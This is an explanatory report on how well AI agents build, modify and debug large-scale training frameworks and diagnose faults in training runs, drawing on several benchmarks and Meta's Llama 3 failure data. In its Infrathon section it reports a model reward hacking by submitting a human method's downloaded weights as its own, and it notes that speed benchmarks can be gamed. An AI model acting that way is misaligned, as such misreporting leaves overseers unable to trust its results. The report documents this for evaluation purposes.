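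Mirendil did not let its agents use ready-made training frameworks. The agents wrote the training software, data pipeline and model code on top of general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, though they could consult popular open-source projects as examples. All the data was public. The company puts the cost at under $10 million, which covers fees for using the agents, data processing and research experiments. It is unclear whether the figure includes the final training run.

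Mirendil tested the model by measuring how well it predicted code from seven repositories it had not trained on. Its loss of 0.222 was the second lowest, behind Kimi K3's 0.193 and ahead of several large open models, including GLM-5.3. Mirendil built the model only for code and chose a test that suits it, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the model would compare more generally. But a pipeline with a serious bug probably wouldn't produce a model that predicts unfamiliar code this well.

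A researcher still directed the work and assessed the results, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). By Zimubang's account, that meant deciding what to try, which results to trust and when to step in. Mirendil has not yet done any post-training on the model, so the project covers only part of a full pipeline. The evidence is also one company's account of its own success, which doesn't show how many similar attempts have failed. Even so, it suggests that a group with chips, money and one very good researcher could now build its own software for large-scale pre-training in a few months. Without that researcher, the group would also have to rely on the agents to direct and assess the work.

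## Can AI extend and repair the frameworks used for large-scale training?

Most teams restarting training would adapt a public framework, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, to their own model and cluster, whereas Mirendil's agents started with an empty repository. Adapting a framework requires working within other people's code, which current agents do much less reliably than building from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built systems on all six tasks of *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, but in a test of changes to existing large-scale training frameworks, the best agent completed fewer than two in five tasks.

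### Thirty-six changes that developers had already made

In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce changes that human developers had made to Megatron-LM, to the RL library verl, and to vLLM, a framework for serving models to users. Each change was a pull request, a set of proposed edits that maintainers review and can merge into the shared code. The researchers started with 21,389 pull requests merged between January 2025 and September 2026, kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines and added tests, and then picked 36 by hand that affect the core of each framework.

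These changes average 17 files and 1,818 lines, and 20 of the 36 need several GPUs to run. Nineteen add a feature and 15 save time, memory or communication. Only one restructures code and one fixes a bug, so the results provide substantial evidence about extending a framework but very little about repairing one.

The agent receives the code from just before the change, a description of what to build, a machine with eight GPUs, and 2.5 hours. It doesn't see the tests. A task counts as complete only if the agent's edits pass at least as many tests as the developers' version.

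### Hidden probes

The tests that developers ship with their changes are too weak for this purpose. In 24 of the 36 tasks, none of these tests checks a numerical result. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 have no test of whether the saving occurs, so an agent could leave out the optimisation and still pass.

One of the verl tasks shows the problem. During RL, the GPUs that train the model must keep sending new weights to the GPUs that generate attempts. The developers' change sends only the values that differ from the previous step, which in the test case is 655 out of 65,536. A patch that sends all of them also leaves the generating GPUs with the right weights, so it passes the official tests, although it sends 100 times as many values as necessary. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, sending every value means moving 64 gigabytes after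 each update.

Deng and colleagues therefore added hidden probes, which are extra tests for requirements that the official tests miss. An agent produces them in four steps:

1. It lists what the original change was supposed to achieve.
2. It writes patches that are wrong on purpose. Each passes every official test but breaks one of the promises, like the patch that sends all 65,536 values.
3. It writes probes to catch them. For the verl task, the probe counts the values sent.
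4. It revises the probes and the wrong patches until the developers' version passes every probe three times in a row, and every wrong patch fails. The old code must fail too, and so must a hollow patch in which the new functions exist but do nothing except raise an error.

Stricter tests can also be unfair, since a correct patch will fail if the tests call a function by a name the agent was never given. A second agent therefore rewrites each task description to state every behaviour and name the tests depend on, without explaining how to implement them.

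### What the agents completed

| Model | All 36 tasks | Megatron-LM (19) | verl (7) | vLLM (10) | Average share of tests passed | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.9% | 52.6% | 42.9% | 10% | 78.8% | 44 |
| HY4 preview | 36.1% | 42.1% | 57.1% | 10% | 83.3% | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 42.1% | 28.6% | 10% | 78.6% | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6% | 42.1% | 28.6% | 10% | 74.3% | 94 |
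| Kimi K3 | 30.6% | 31.6% | 57.1% | 10% | 75.8% | 136 |
| GLM 5.3 | 25.0% | 26.3% | 42.9% | 10% | 76.7% | 137 |

GPT-6 Sol completed 14 tasks, 10 of them in Megatron-LM, the most important framework for large-scale pre-training. Each agent tried each task only once, so the overall percentages have a margin of error of roughly 16 points, which is too wide to rank the models below the top one with much confidence.

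The models passed between 74% and 83% of the tests on an average task but completed at most 39% of the tasks. This gap is expected because a single failed test fails the whole task. If a task has 30 tests and a patch has an independent 97% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 30 is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Real tests are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how a patch can pass almost every test and still fail the task.

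Of the 216 patches, 102 passed every official test, but 33 of those (32%) failed a probe. The failure rate was highest in verl, where 17 of the 35 patches that passed the official tests failed a probe. GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven verl tasks but the probes on only three. A group without experienced engineers would probably rely on the tests that come with the framework, so it would have accepted all seven patches.

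The task descriptions mattered even more. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro the developers' original descriptions for the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, and with the probes included, neither model completed any of them. Much of this is due to the grading, because an agent that has to guess a function's name will usually guess wrong. A group working on its own copy of Megatron-LM could let the agent choose the names, but someone would still have to write down what the change must do. For *InfraDev*, an agent that had seen the finished solution wrote this description, so in this respect the 38.9% overstates how well agents would do without such help.

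In other respects it is probably too low. The researchers did not test Anthropic's models, which lead the two benchmarks described below. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 used most of the 150 minutes on average, so some of their runs probably ran out of time. But GPT-6 Sol stopped after 44 minutes on average, so lack of time does not explain most of its failures.

Two of the paper's authors work for Tencent, which makes HY4 preview, the model that came second overall and passed the largest share of tests. The tests are automatic, which limits how much this connection could have influenced the scores, but an independent rerun would be more convincing.

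### How the patches went wrong

Deng and colleagues examined 1,754 failed tests from the five models other than GPT-6 Sol. They sorted most of the errors into three classes, and a patch can have errors in more than one:

| Class | Patches affected, out of 180 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: the code does not fit the program around it | 85 | A function no longer accepts what the rest of the framework passes to it |
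| Behavioural: the values are right, but the code misses another requirement | 51 | Peak memory does not fall, although that was the purpose of the change |
| Numerical: the code computes wrong values | 24 | A loss that should be exactly 0 comes out as 19.95 |

Structural errors are the most direct evidence that agents struggle with other people's code. Some crash the program at once and are easy to find. Others involve data that persists between calls, such as a cache or a counter, so the first call works but a later one fails. Of the 35 patches with errors of this kind, 15 failed only the hidden probes, because the official tests mostly check one call at a time. A training run makes the same calls hundreds of thousands of times, so it can hit errors that those tests miss.

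All the numerical errors came from using the wrong formula and none from rounding alone, which was the opposite of the researchers' own experience as engineers. In another example, the code adds up the gradients from all the data-parallel copies of a model instead of averaging them, so with eight copies the gradients are eight times too large.

Many of the behavioural errors appeared only with CUDA graphs switched on. A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of GPU operations that the program can replay, which saves Python the time of issuing each one. The replay skips the Python code between the operations, so if that code updates a counter or checks a condition at every step, the updates and checks silently stop. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of the patches had an error that appeared only under particular conditions, compared with 15% on the other tasks. The code had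 worked without CUDA graphs, which is how agents usually test it.

In 94 of 103 runs with detailed logs, the agents wrote their own tests, with 5,532 checks in all. But fewer than 2% of these checks measured memory, time or communication. Eleven of the logged runs failed a requirement on one of these, and the agent had written a check for that requirement in only one of the eleven.

This weakness seems partly fixable. Deng and colleagues turned their findings into a page of advice telling the agent to find everything that uses a function before changing it, compare each new calculation with a simple version in plain PyTorch, and measure any saving the task asks for. With this advice, GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the Megatron-LM tasks rose from 42.1% to 52.6%.

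The gain of only two tasks, from 8 to 10, could be luck. The researchers also derived the advice partly from this model's failures on these same tasks. They suspected that OpenAI's service was running a degraded version of GPT-5.6 Sol around the time of the original test, so a later run might have gone better even without the advice. Still, the advice takes almost no effort to use, and an experienced engineer would recommend much the same.

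### Beating the engineers' speed

Many changes to a framework are meant to make it faster, and these are easier to grade because speed can be measured. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built 54 such tasks from merged changes to vLLM and SGLang, and told the agent where the bottleneck was. They warn that agents can game a benchmark that relies heavily on running time. Φ-Bench, released in September 2026, also covers training code, and in its most open-ended tasks the agent has to find the bottleneck itself.

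The best model on its 85 tasks, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.5% overall and 56.4% on training. These scores are similar to those from *InfraDev* but not directly comparable, because Ding and colleagues score speed tasks on the logarithmic scale described at the start, which gives an agent zero for matching the human engineers. An agent that makes the code 1.4 times as fast, where the engineers reached 1.5, also scores zero, even though a 40% speedup would be very valuable to a team training models.

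The score also depends on how much the engineers had achieved. The smallest human speed-up in the benchmark is about 1.1. On that task, an agent that reaches 1.15 scores 0.47, and one that reaches 1.21 gets full marks. If the engineers had made the code 10 times as fast, the agent would need to make it about 30 times as fast to score the same 0.47. The 56.4% on training therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5 can do 56% of the work, and on the speed tasks an agent can score low and still produce useful results.

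The results by type of task are more informative:

| Model | One kernel (55 tasks) | Work across a repository (20) | Open-ended optimisation (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.2% | 21.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1% | 19.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.5% | 14.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.1% | 11.5% | 2.0% |

In the open-ended tasks, the agent gets a workload and a goal, such as lower latency or a better model for a fixed amount of compute, and may change anything in the repository. Opus 5 did nearly three times as well on these as on the tasks in the middle column, which require building or speeding up a particular feature across several files. Open-ended tasks let the agent choose which parts of the code to change and avoid those it doesn't understand.

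The rules also help explain the gap. An almost complete feature earns no credit, while on speed tasks other than the single kernels, the agent may submit up to 16 versions and keep the best. The 62.9% is a rough figure because there are only ten open-ended tasks.

Ding and colleagues closely read the logs of one open-ended task, in which agents had to train the best possible mixture-of-experts model with fixed compute. Training slowed after Opus 5 made one change. Opus 5 traced this to PyTorch recompiling the code, a one-time delay, and repeated the comparison with both versions already compiled. The slowdown disappeared, and Opus 5 kept the change because it improved the model. Weaker models more often attributed better or worse results to whatever they had edited last. DeepSeek V4 Pro wasted a submission on a checkpoint that would not load, a problem that a short trial would have revealed.

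Every Φ-Bench task runs on a single Nvidia H20 GPU, so the benchmark is weaker evidence than *InfraDev* about code that has to work across many chips.

### What longer runs add

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most Φ-Bench runs lasted at most 1.5 hours. Its own benchmark gives agents 12 hours for each of 11 optimisation tasks on single operations, such as attention, and 24 hours for each of 14 on larger components or complete workflows. Ten of the 25 tasks concern training. In one, the agent speeds up a full post-training step for a small Qwen model. In another, it has to make a model better at household tasks in a text game, and the score is the improvement per hour of training.

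Six models each attempted every task once. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half of its time. The median of these late gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. Progress often came after a long standstill. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at a score of 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58.

Longer runs helped most on the largest tasks. On six tasks, Hu and colleagues compared one long run by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 with the best of four runs a quarter as long, which together used the same number of GPU-hours. The best short run's score was 102.6% of the long run's for single operations, 96.9% for larger components and 77.3% for complete workflows. Restarting an agent and keeping the best result, which worked well on RE-Bench, is therefore a poor way to improve a whole training system, where later improvements build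 on earlier ones. On complete workflows, the median run needed about 10 of its 24 hours to get within 10% of its final score.

Agents often stop before their time runs out. The *Infrathon* harness prompts an agent to continue if it tries to stop early. In three runs that the researchers examined, agents that had declared their work finished went on to improve it by 7%, 14% and 25%. Stopping early may also have hurt GPT-6 Sol's short runs on *InfraDev*, though more time would have helped only if the agent had tested for the right things.

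Opus 5.5 had the best result on 17 of the 25 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on six. In most tasks, the reported scores show which model did best but not how it compares with human engineers. One exception is a task on compressing a video model's memory of earlier frames. The published human method compresses this memory by a factor of 6.8 on average, while Opus 5.5's version compresses it by a factor of 19.9, with better video quality.

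The logs also contain failures like those on *InfraDev*. Qwen compared 20 versions of a kernel without noticing that the program was running the same stored copy every time. GLM 5.3 Flash changed a function, but its speed test called a different function with the same name. On a low-precision attention task, both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.5 performed two steps in the wrong order, but their code still passed the public tests with errors well below the limit. A separate model that checked every submission against the instructions caught the mistake. It also caught Opus 5.5 reward hacking on the compression task by downloading the human method's weights and submitting them as its own.

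### Why building anew is easier

A framework like Megatron-LM has to work for every model, chip and form of parallelism that its users might choose. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this burden a "generality tax". The 128,275 lines of Megatron-LM's main directory include nearly 1,000 branches that depend on the user's settings, or about one in every 134 lines. Any one training run needs only a small part of this code, but anyone who changes the framework has to keep the rest working too.

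Generality also makes a framework slower. To save time, Megatron-LM can send data between GPUs while they compute. With tensor parallelism, this requires a single queue of work on each GPU so that operations start in the right order, while expert parallelism requires more than one queue so that sending and computing can happen at the same time. One setting controls the number of queues for the whole program, so a team that uses both kinds of parallelism has to give up one of the savings. A program written for one model can fix the order of operations directly and get both savings.

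He et al. had AI agents write training frameworks from empty repositories, one for each of seven combinations of model and chip. The models had 130 million to 16 billion parameters. On Nvidia H100s, the new frameworks used 5% to 18% more of the chips' theoretical speed than Megatron-LM did. On Huawei's Ascend chips, they used 16% and 33% more than the usual software did.

The agents needed the old framework as a reference because they first had to reproduce its calculations bit for bit. One program at that stage ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agents could then merge or reorder operations, as long as the trained models stayed equally good. In three longer training runs, the models' average benchmark scores were within one percentage point of those of models trained with the standard software.

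This approach avoids the main weakness of *VibeTensor*, whose agents tested most parts separately and produced software much slower than PyTorch. It would also suit a group that has lost its engineers, because Megatron-LM is public and can be used to check that the new program is correct. For a model with half a billion parameters, the agents' program became faster than Megatron-LM after about ten hours and kept improving for two or three more days. But the speed tests used at most eight chips, and the longer runs used at most 32. Every new combination of model and chip also needs a new program.

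The size and layout of a codebase also affect how much work an agent has to do. *PithTrain* (2026) describes a framework for mixture-of-experts models that has 11,000 lines, compared with 149,000 for Megatron-LM (counts vary with the version and what is included). The paper tests one agent on the same tasks in several frameworks, whereas most benchmarks test several agents on the same code. To add a new model design, the agent needed up to 62% fewer steps in the small framework than in Megatron-LM.

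One reason is that Megatron-LM assembles a model's layers while the program runs, from a specification in another file. An agent reading the code for a layer can't tell which version of each part will run until it finds that specification. In the small framework, each model has its own file that names its parts directly, so a change that affects every model has to be made in every file. Megatron-LM's design might have had an advantage for such changes, but the researchers left them out of their test. They also supplied written instructions for adding a model, so the code is not the only reason for the difference. The small framework was faster than Megatron-LM on four of five training set-ups and about 5% slower on the other.

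Zhou and colleagues happened to observe one model taking both approaches to the same problem. Working alone on the serving task, GPT-6.1 Sol discarded the slow example server within the first hour, wrote its own engine and earned $9.70 per GPU-hour. In a second run, the researchers required it to delegate at least five jobs to helper agents. It delegated only small pieces of work, such as single kernels, so it ended up patching the example server. That version earned $2.09 per GPU-hour. Coordinating the helpers also took time away from experiments, so the choice of design may not explain the whole difference. Opus 5.5, which gave its helpers larger jobs and GPUs for testing, earned more with helpers than without.

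An agent that starts from scratch can also build its engine for just one model, one kind of machine and one workload. *ServerBench* (2026) also sets tasks of this kind, asking agents to turn a minimal server into a specialised one and compete with vLLM and SGLang. These general frameworks include code for thousands of other users, but they get no credit for it in such a test.

### How far the results conflict

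The benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so their scores do not measure the difficulty of existing code alone:

| Benchmark | Best model | Time per task | What earns credit | Existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SINGULARITY-BENCH* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 to 12 hours | Any valid result, compared with a human-built system | Mostly minimal |
| *InfraDev* | GPT-6 Sol | 2.5 hours | Passing every test that the developers' version passes | A whole production framework |
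| Φ-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | Mostly up to 1.5 hours | Beating the engineers' speed, or passing every test | From one file to a whole repository |
| *Infrathon* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 or 24 hours | The best valid score, with no upper limit on most tasks | A component or workflow, with set limits on what may change |

The choice of models explains part of the contrast. On Φ-Bench's repository tasks, Opus 5 scored 21.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.0%, so an Anthropic model might well have come first on *InfraDev*. It would probably still have failed many tasks, because Opus 5 did much worse on this kind of work than on open-ended optimisation.

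The pass standard probably explains more. Opus 5.5's RL system in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* only had to produce one good model. Nobody checked whether it could train another model, resume after a crash on a different number of GPUs, or run with CUDA graphs enabled. A developer who contributes to verl has to think about all of these cases. If Zhou and colleagues had written hidden probes for them, the agents' systems would probably have failed some. A group that wants a single trained model could accept such failures, but a laboratory with hundreds of people working on shared code could not.

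But the difficulty of fitting patches to existing code is not just an effect of grading. Nearly half of the *InfraDev* patches contained structural errors, defined as errors caused by a poor fit with the surrounding program.

A group that depends on agents would therefore be better off letting them write a small system for its own model and cluster, and using Megatron-LM mainly to check the results. If it needs to change Megatron-LM, it should expect about a third of the patches that pass every official test to be wrong, and have someone measure whether the promised savings occur. The advantage of a new system will shrink once the group wants a second model or a larger cluster, because its agents will then have to change existing code too, although the codebase will be smaller than Megatron-LM's.

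## Can AI diagnose failures in large training runs?

On a large enough cluster, a training run will stop several times a day even if its software has no bugs, because chips, cables and power supplies break. Someone then has to find the cause, often among thousands of nearly identical logs, while expensive hardware sits idle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures on these interruptions from Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days of pre-training, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for instance to upgrade firmware or change a setting, and the other 419 were unexpected.

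### One interruption every three hours

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts, such as network cards and disks | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts with no known cause | 7 | 2% |

Meta reports the GPU share as 58.7%, but its counts add up to 64%. The difference comes from one line, which lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total when they make up 35%.

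The average time between unexpected interruptions was

54 × 24 hours / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

The individual chips were quite reliable. The cluster averaged about 2,100 GPU-days between interruptions, so a single GPU, with its share of the machine and network around it, would cause one about every six years. A cluster stops so often because its chips work in lockstep. Meta ran 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs, and all of them had to finish one training step before any could start the next. One failed GPU could force the whole job to restart.

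At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster with ten times as many chips would stop about every 19 minutes. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If that held over the 54 days, Meta lost an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption, including the restart and the work lost since the last checkpoint. Losing 17 minutes out of every 19 would leave almost no time for training. A much larger cluster therefore needs more reliable hardware, faster recovery, or software that can keep training without the failed machine.

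Agents rarely encounter hardware faults in tests because the training runs are small and short. The training tasks in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* use four GPUs for 12 hours, or two GPU-days. At Meta's failure rate, about one such run in a thousand would hit a fault, so researchers would have to plant faults to test how agents handle them.

### Faults without an error message

A dead chip is the easiest failure to diagnose. The machine reports an error, and the software excludes that machine, loads the last checkpoint and resumes training. Most of the diagnostic work goes into faults with less obvious signs.

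One of these is a hang. GPUs constantly exchange results through operations that every GPU in a group must join. If one stalls, the others wait for it, and none reports an error. On Meta's cluster, a broken link inside a machine often looked like a memory operation that never finished. Engineers look for the source of a hang with a flight recorder, a tool that keeps each GPU's most recent communication records. If 127 GPUs in a group have started operation 5,000 and one is still on operation 4,999, engineers would check that one first, although it might itself be waiting for something else, such as data from a disk.

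A GPU can also slow down without failing. If a training step normally takes five seconds and one GPU needs six, the whole step takes six because the others wait for it. Meta's engineers wrote tools that rank the most suspicious communications between GPUs, and checking the first few was usually enough to find the slow one. Some slowdowns aren't faults. The speed of Meta's run varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat, and an agent that didn't know this could spend hours looking for a bug.

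In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Because the copies of the model combine their gradients, the error can reach all of them within one step, and the next checkpoint saves the damage. Restarting from that checkpoint doesn't help, so the engineers have to work out when the corruption began. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count excludes any cases that went undetected.

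A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. An odd batch of data, too high a learning rate, a corrupted number or a bug can cause one. Many spikes fade by themselves. When one doesn't, engineers commonly restart from an earlier checkpoint and skip the data just before the jump. Meta saw few spikes in this run and never had to step in to stop the model from diverging.

The most expensive faults may be bugs that lower the quality of the model without stopping the run, like the parallelism bug in SmolLM3 or the wrong formulas that agents wrote on *InfraDev*. The loss still falls, only less than it should, so engineers can notice the problem only if they know what to expect. Meta had two ways of knowing:

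- It trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and used them to forecast how well the large one would do on a benchmark. The forecast turned out slightly too low.
- It compared the training loss under different layouts of parallelism. The layout changes where each calculation happens but should hardly change the result, so a difference points to an error. Meta fixed several numerical problems this way.

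An agent could run the second check on a few machines before the main run begins.

Wrong results are a common complaint outside large clusters too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts failures reported by users of open-source language models. It counts 431 crashes, mostly caused by the user's own set-up, and 239 cases of incorrect behaviour, about a sixth of which came from the tokeniser or other text processing. There were only 19 hangs, and the most common cause, responsible for eight of them, was problems with distributed computing. A group moving from one machine to many will therefore meet kinds of failure that are rare in its earlier experience and in most public bug reports.

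### Restarting after a known fault

Only three of Meta's 466 training interruptions required significant manual work. Ordinary software, not a language model, handled the rest automatically. A team with such software doesn't need AI to handle these interruptions.

A group without it could start with something simpler. An agent could take minutes to write a rule that starts a new job automatically when one ends. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, had to submit a new job by hand after every error. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that Slurm, a widely used cluster job scheduler, can do this automatically.

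Meta's engineers modified Nvidia's communication library so that PyTorch could detect which operation had stalled and on which GPU. They also made start-up and checkpointing faster. Current agents can probably write much of this code, but it is hard to test without a cluster that fails often.

A group that starts with new hardware may need such tools sooner than Meta's figures suggest. The Salamandra team trained on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, which made faulty GPUs more likely and maintenance more frequent.

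### Finding an unknown cause

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests models on 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The problems include unexplained losses of performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. The model can search the code and the records of the run, and then has to explain the cause. Its score is the share of problems it gets right on a single attempt.

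In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared three models on this test. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%. OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, because a review had found that some of the problems were impossible to solve with the information provided. The scores were therefore too low, but probably not by much. Even if half the problems had been impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved only 11.6% of the rest.

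Results are much better on another internal test, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. These bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5, though the model was less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longest. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, and OpenAI then reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs.

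GPT-5.5 therefore solved about half of one set of real problems and almost none of the other. The flawed questions explain part of this gap, and the rest probably comes from how OpenAI chose the problems. The cause of a bug in a research experiment is usually somewhere in the code or the logs, so a model that reads quickly has a good chance of finding it. When a problem stops a whole team for more than a day, the team has already searched there without solving it. The 41 bugs are the better guide to everyday debugging, while the retired test was closer to the most serious problems in a large run. No later model has a known score on the retired test.

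OpenAI did not consider GPT-6 Astra equal to a good mid-career research engineer, its standard for "High" AI self-improvement. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at that level and GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A model at that level should be able to find many of the bugs in a new pipeline. However, a good research engineer may never have run a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, so the rating doesn't show how well the model would do on one.

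Researchers have built public tests of fault diagnosis for other kinds of large systems. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) contains 120 real incidents from 11 programs that store data, coordinate machines or process streams of events. The agent has to find the responsible code, and usually has little to go on:

- 68% of the failure reports don't mention the function at fault.
- 63% contain no usable stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program fails.
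- In 46% of the incidents, the cause lies in more than one block of code.

A hung training run gives engineers few clues about the cause. Software caused only 13% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's training run on 16,384 chips, so an agent that searched only the code would usually miss the cause. It would first have to determine whether the fault was in the code, the network or a chip, and if it was a chip, which one.

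*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines how agents reach a diagnosis. The researchers analysed 5,000 attempts to find faults in microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. Agents that named the right service often could not explain how the fault had spread from it to the others. In successful attempts, agents tended to keep to the affected services and use the evidence they retrieved, whereas in failed attempts they investigated unaffected services or ignored decisive evidence.

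A group that only wants its run to continue may just need to know which machine failed and replace that machine. The explanation matters when the fault comes back. If a GPU stalled because a bug elsewhere sent it the wrong amount of data, a new GPU will stall too.

Part of this weakness comes from the harness. The researchers built a prototype, DiagGuard, to prevent the mistakes they had seen most often, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations they tested. A similar tool might help on training clusters, but the evidence is indirect because these gains were on microservices.

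Developers' accounts of using AI to train models mostly leave out diagnosis. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol identified the training configurations, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. Starting a run this way takes different skills from finding out why one failed. Mirendil's announcement is more relevant, since its agents did nearly all the debugging for a model that may be as large as Llama 3. But without a record of the faults, outsiders cannot tell how many were hard to find or how often the researcher pointed the agents to the cause.

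### Deciding whether to continue a doubtful run

Engineers sometimes see a warning sign, such as a loss slightly above the forecast, and have to decide before they know the cause whether to continue, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or stop and investigate. Meta's cluster used about 393,000 GPU-hours a day, which would cost about $1.2 million at the nanochat example's price of roughly $3 per GPU-hour.

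Suppose that a one-day pause would settle whether there is a fault. If there is one, continuing wastes every day until it becomes obvious. The expected loss from continuing is then

p × d days

where p is the probability of a serious fault and d is the number of days before it would show itself. With a 10% chance of a fault that would be obvious in five days, continuing costs half a day on average, which is less than the pause. If the fault would stay hidden for 20 days, continuing costs two days, and the team should stop. In practice, a team can also investigate on spare machines while the run goes on.

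The formula is simple, but p and d are hard to estimate. An experienced engineer estimates them from earlier runs, most of which nobody outside the company has seen. An agent may have read the few public logbooks, but these describe other models on other clusters.

Small experiments are easier to repeat when something goes wrong. When training slowed down on Φ-Bench, Claude Opus 5 could run the comparison again. It would be impractical to repeat a two-month run on 16,384 GPUs to find out whether stopping it would have been better.

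People also make decisions during a run that have nothing to do with faults. While the 405-billion-parameter model was training, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider poor. Meta had to predict how each change would affect the finished model.

No known public benchmark measures how well an agent makes decisions during a large training run, such as whether to continue it. One could build a modest version from past runs with public records, such as Olmo 3's, by showing an agent the logs up to a certain day and asking it whether to continue. The records would show what happened after the team's choice, but not what would have happened after a different one. The test would also need records of many runs that went wrong, which developers rarely publish.

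### How far the tests are from a frontier run

| Run | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pre-training run by an agent in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Olmo 3, larger model | about 10²⁴ | about 7,500 |
| Llama 3, largest model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 270,000 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 3.6 million |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Newer runs may well be larger, but the leading developers seldom publish their compute figures.

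No known public test covers an agent's work on a training run with thousands of chips. In OpenAI's pre-training test, an agent speeds up the training of a small language model on one H100. OpenAI cautions in the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that a good result on this test does not show that an agent can plan and operate a frontier-scale run.

How much the gap matters depends on the fault. A wrong formula usually gives wrong results on eight GPUs as well, so an agent can find it in a small copy of the system. But a timing bug that occurs only once in a million GPU-hours would stop a cluster of 16,384 GPUs about every two and a half days, while on a single machine with eight GPUs it would appear about once in 14 years. Engineers have to find a bug like that on the large cluster itself, using whatever the logs recorded.

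A group with even a modest cluster could close part of the gap by deliberately causing faults, such as slowing down one GPU, cutting a network link or changing a number in memory, and seeing whether an agent finds the cause. Grading would be simple because the cause of each fault would be known. But the test would cover only faults that somebody had thought to plant, and large runs also produce faults that nobody has seen before.

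## How does AI perform when the answer is unknown or no test is supplied?

A frontier pipeline also contains many choices that its developers never published. For example, Moonshot left the three constants of its RL update out of the Kimi K2.5 report, and many developers disclose less. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such details private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

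A new team has to recover these choices by experiment. It proposes a change, trains a model with it and judges whether the result is better, often without a test for when the work is good enough. This work is closer to research than to engineering, and agents are less reliable at it.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), a post-training method that people had recently developed. In ordinary RL, a model gets little more than a low score for a failed attempt. In SDPO, it also gets feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and is trained towards what it would have written with that feedback.

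Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline, and do all the work itself, from the first idea to the analysis. The score compares the agent's improvement with the human one:

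share of the human gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline solved 50% of a set of problems and SDPO solved 60%, an agent that reached 51.5% would score 15%.

Sol scored 15% when the methods were compared after similar running times. A generous reading would give it 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even the small gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. According to Owen's full report, Fable 5 scored 2%, which is practically no improvement.

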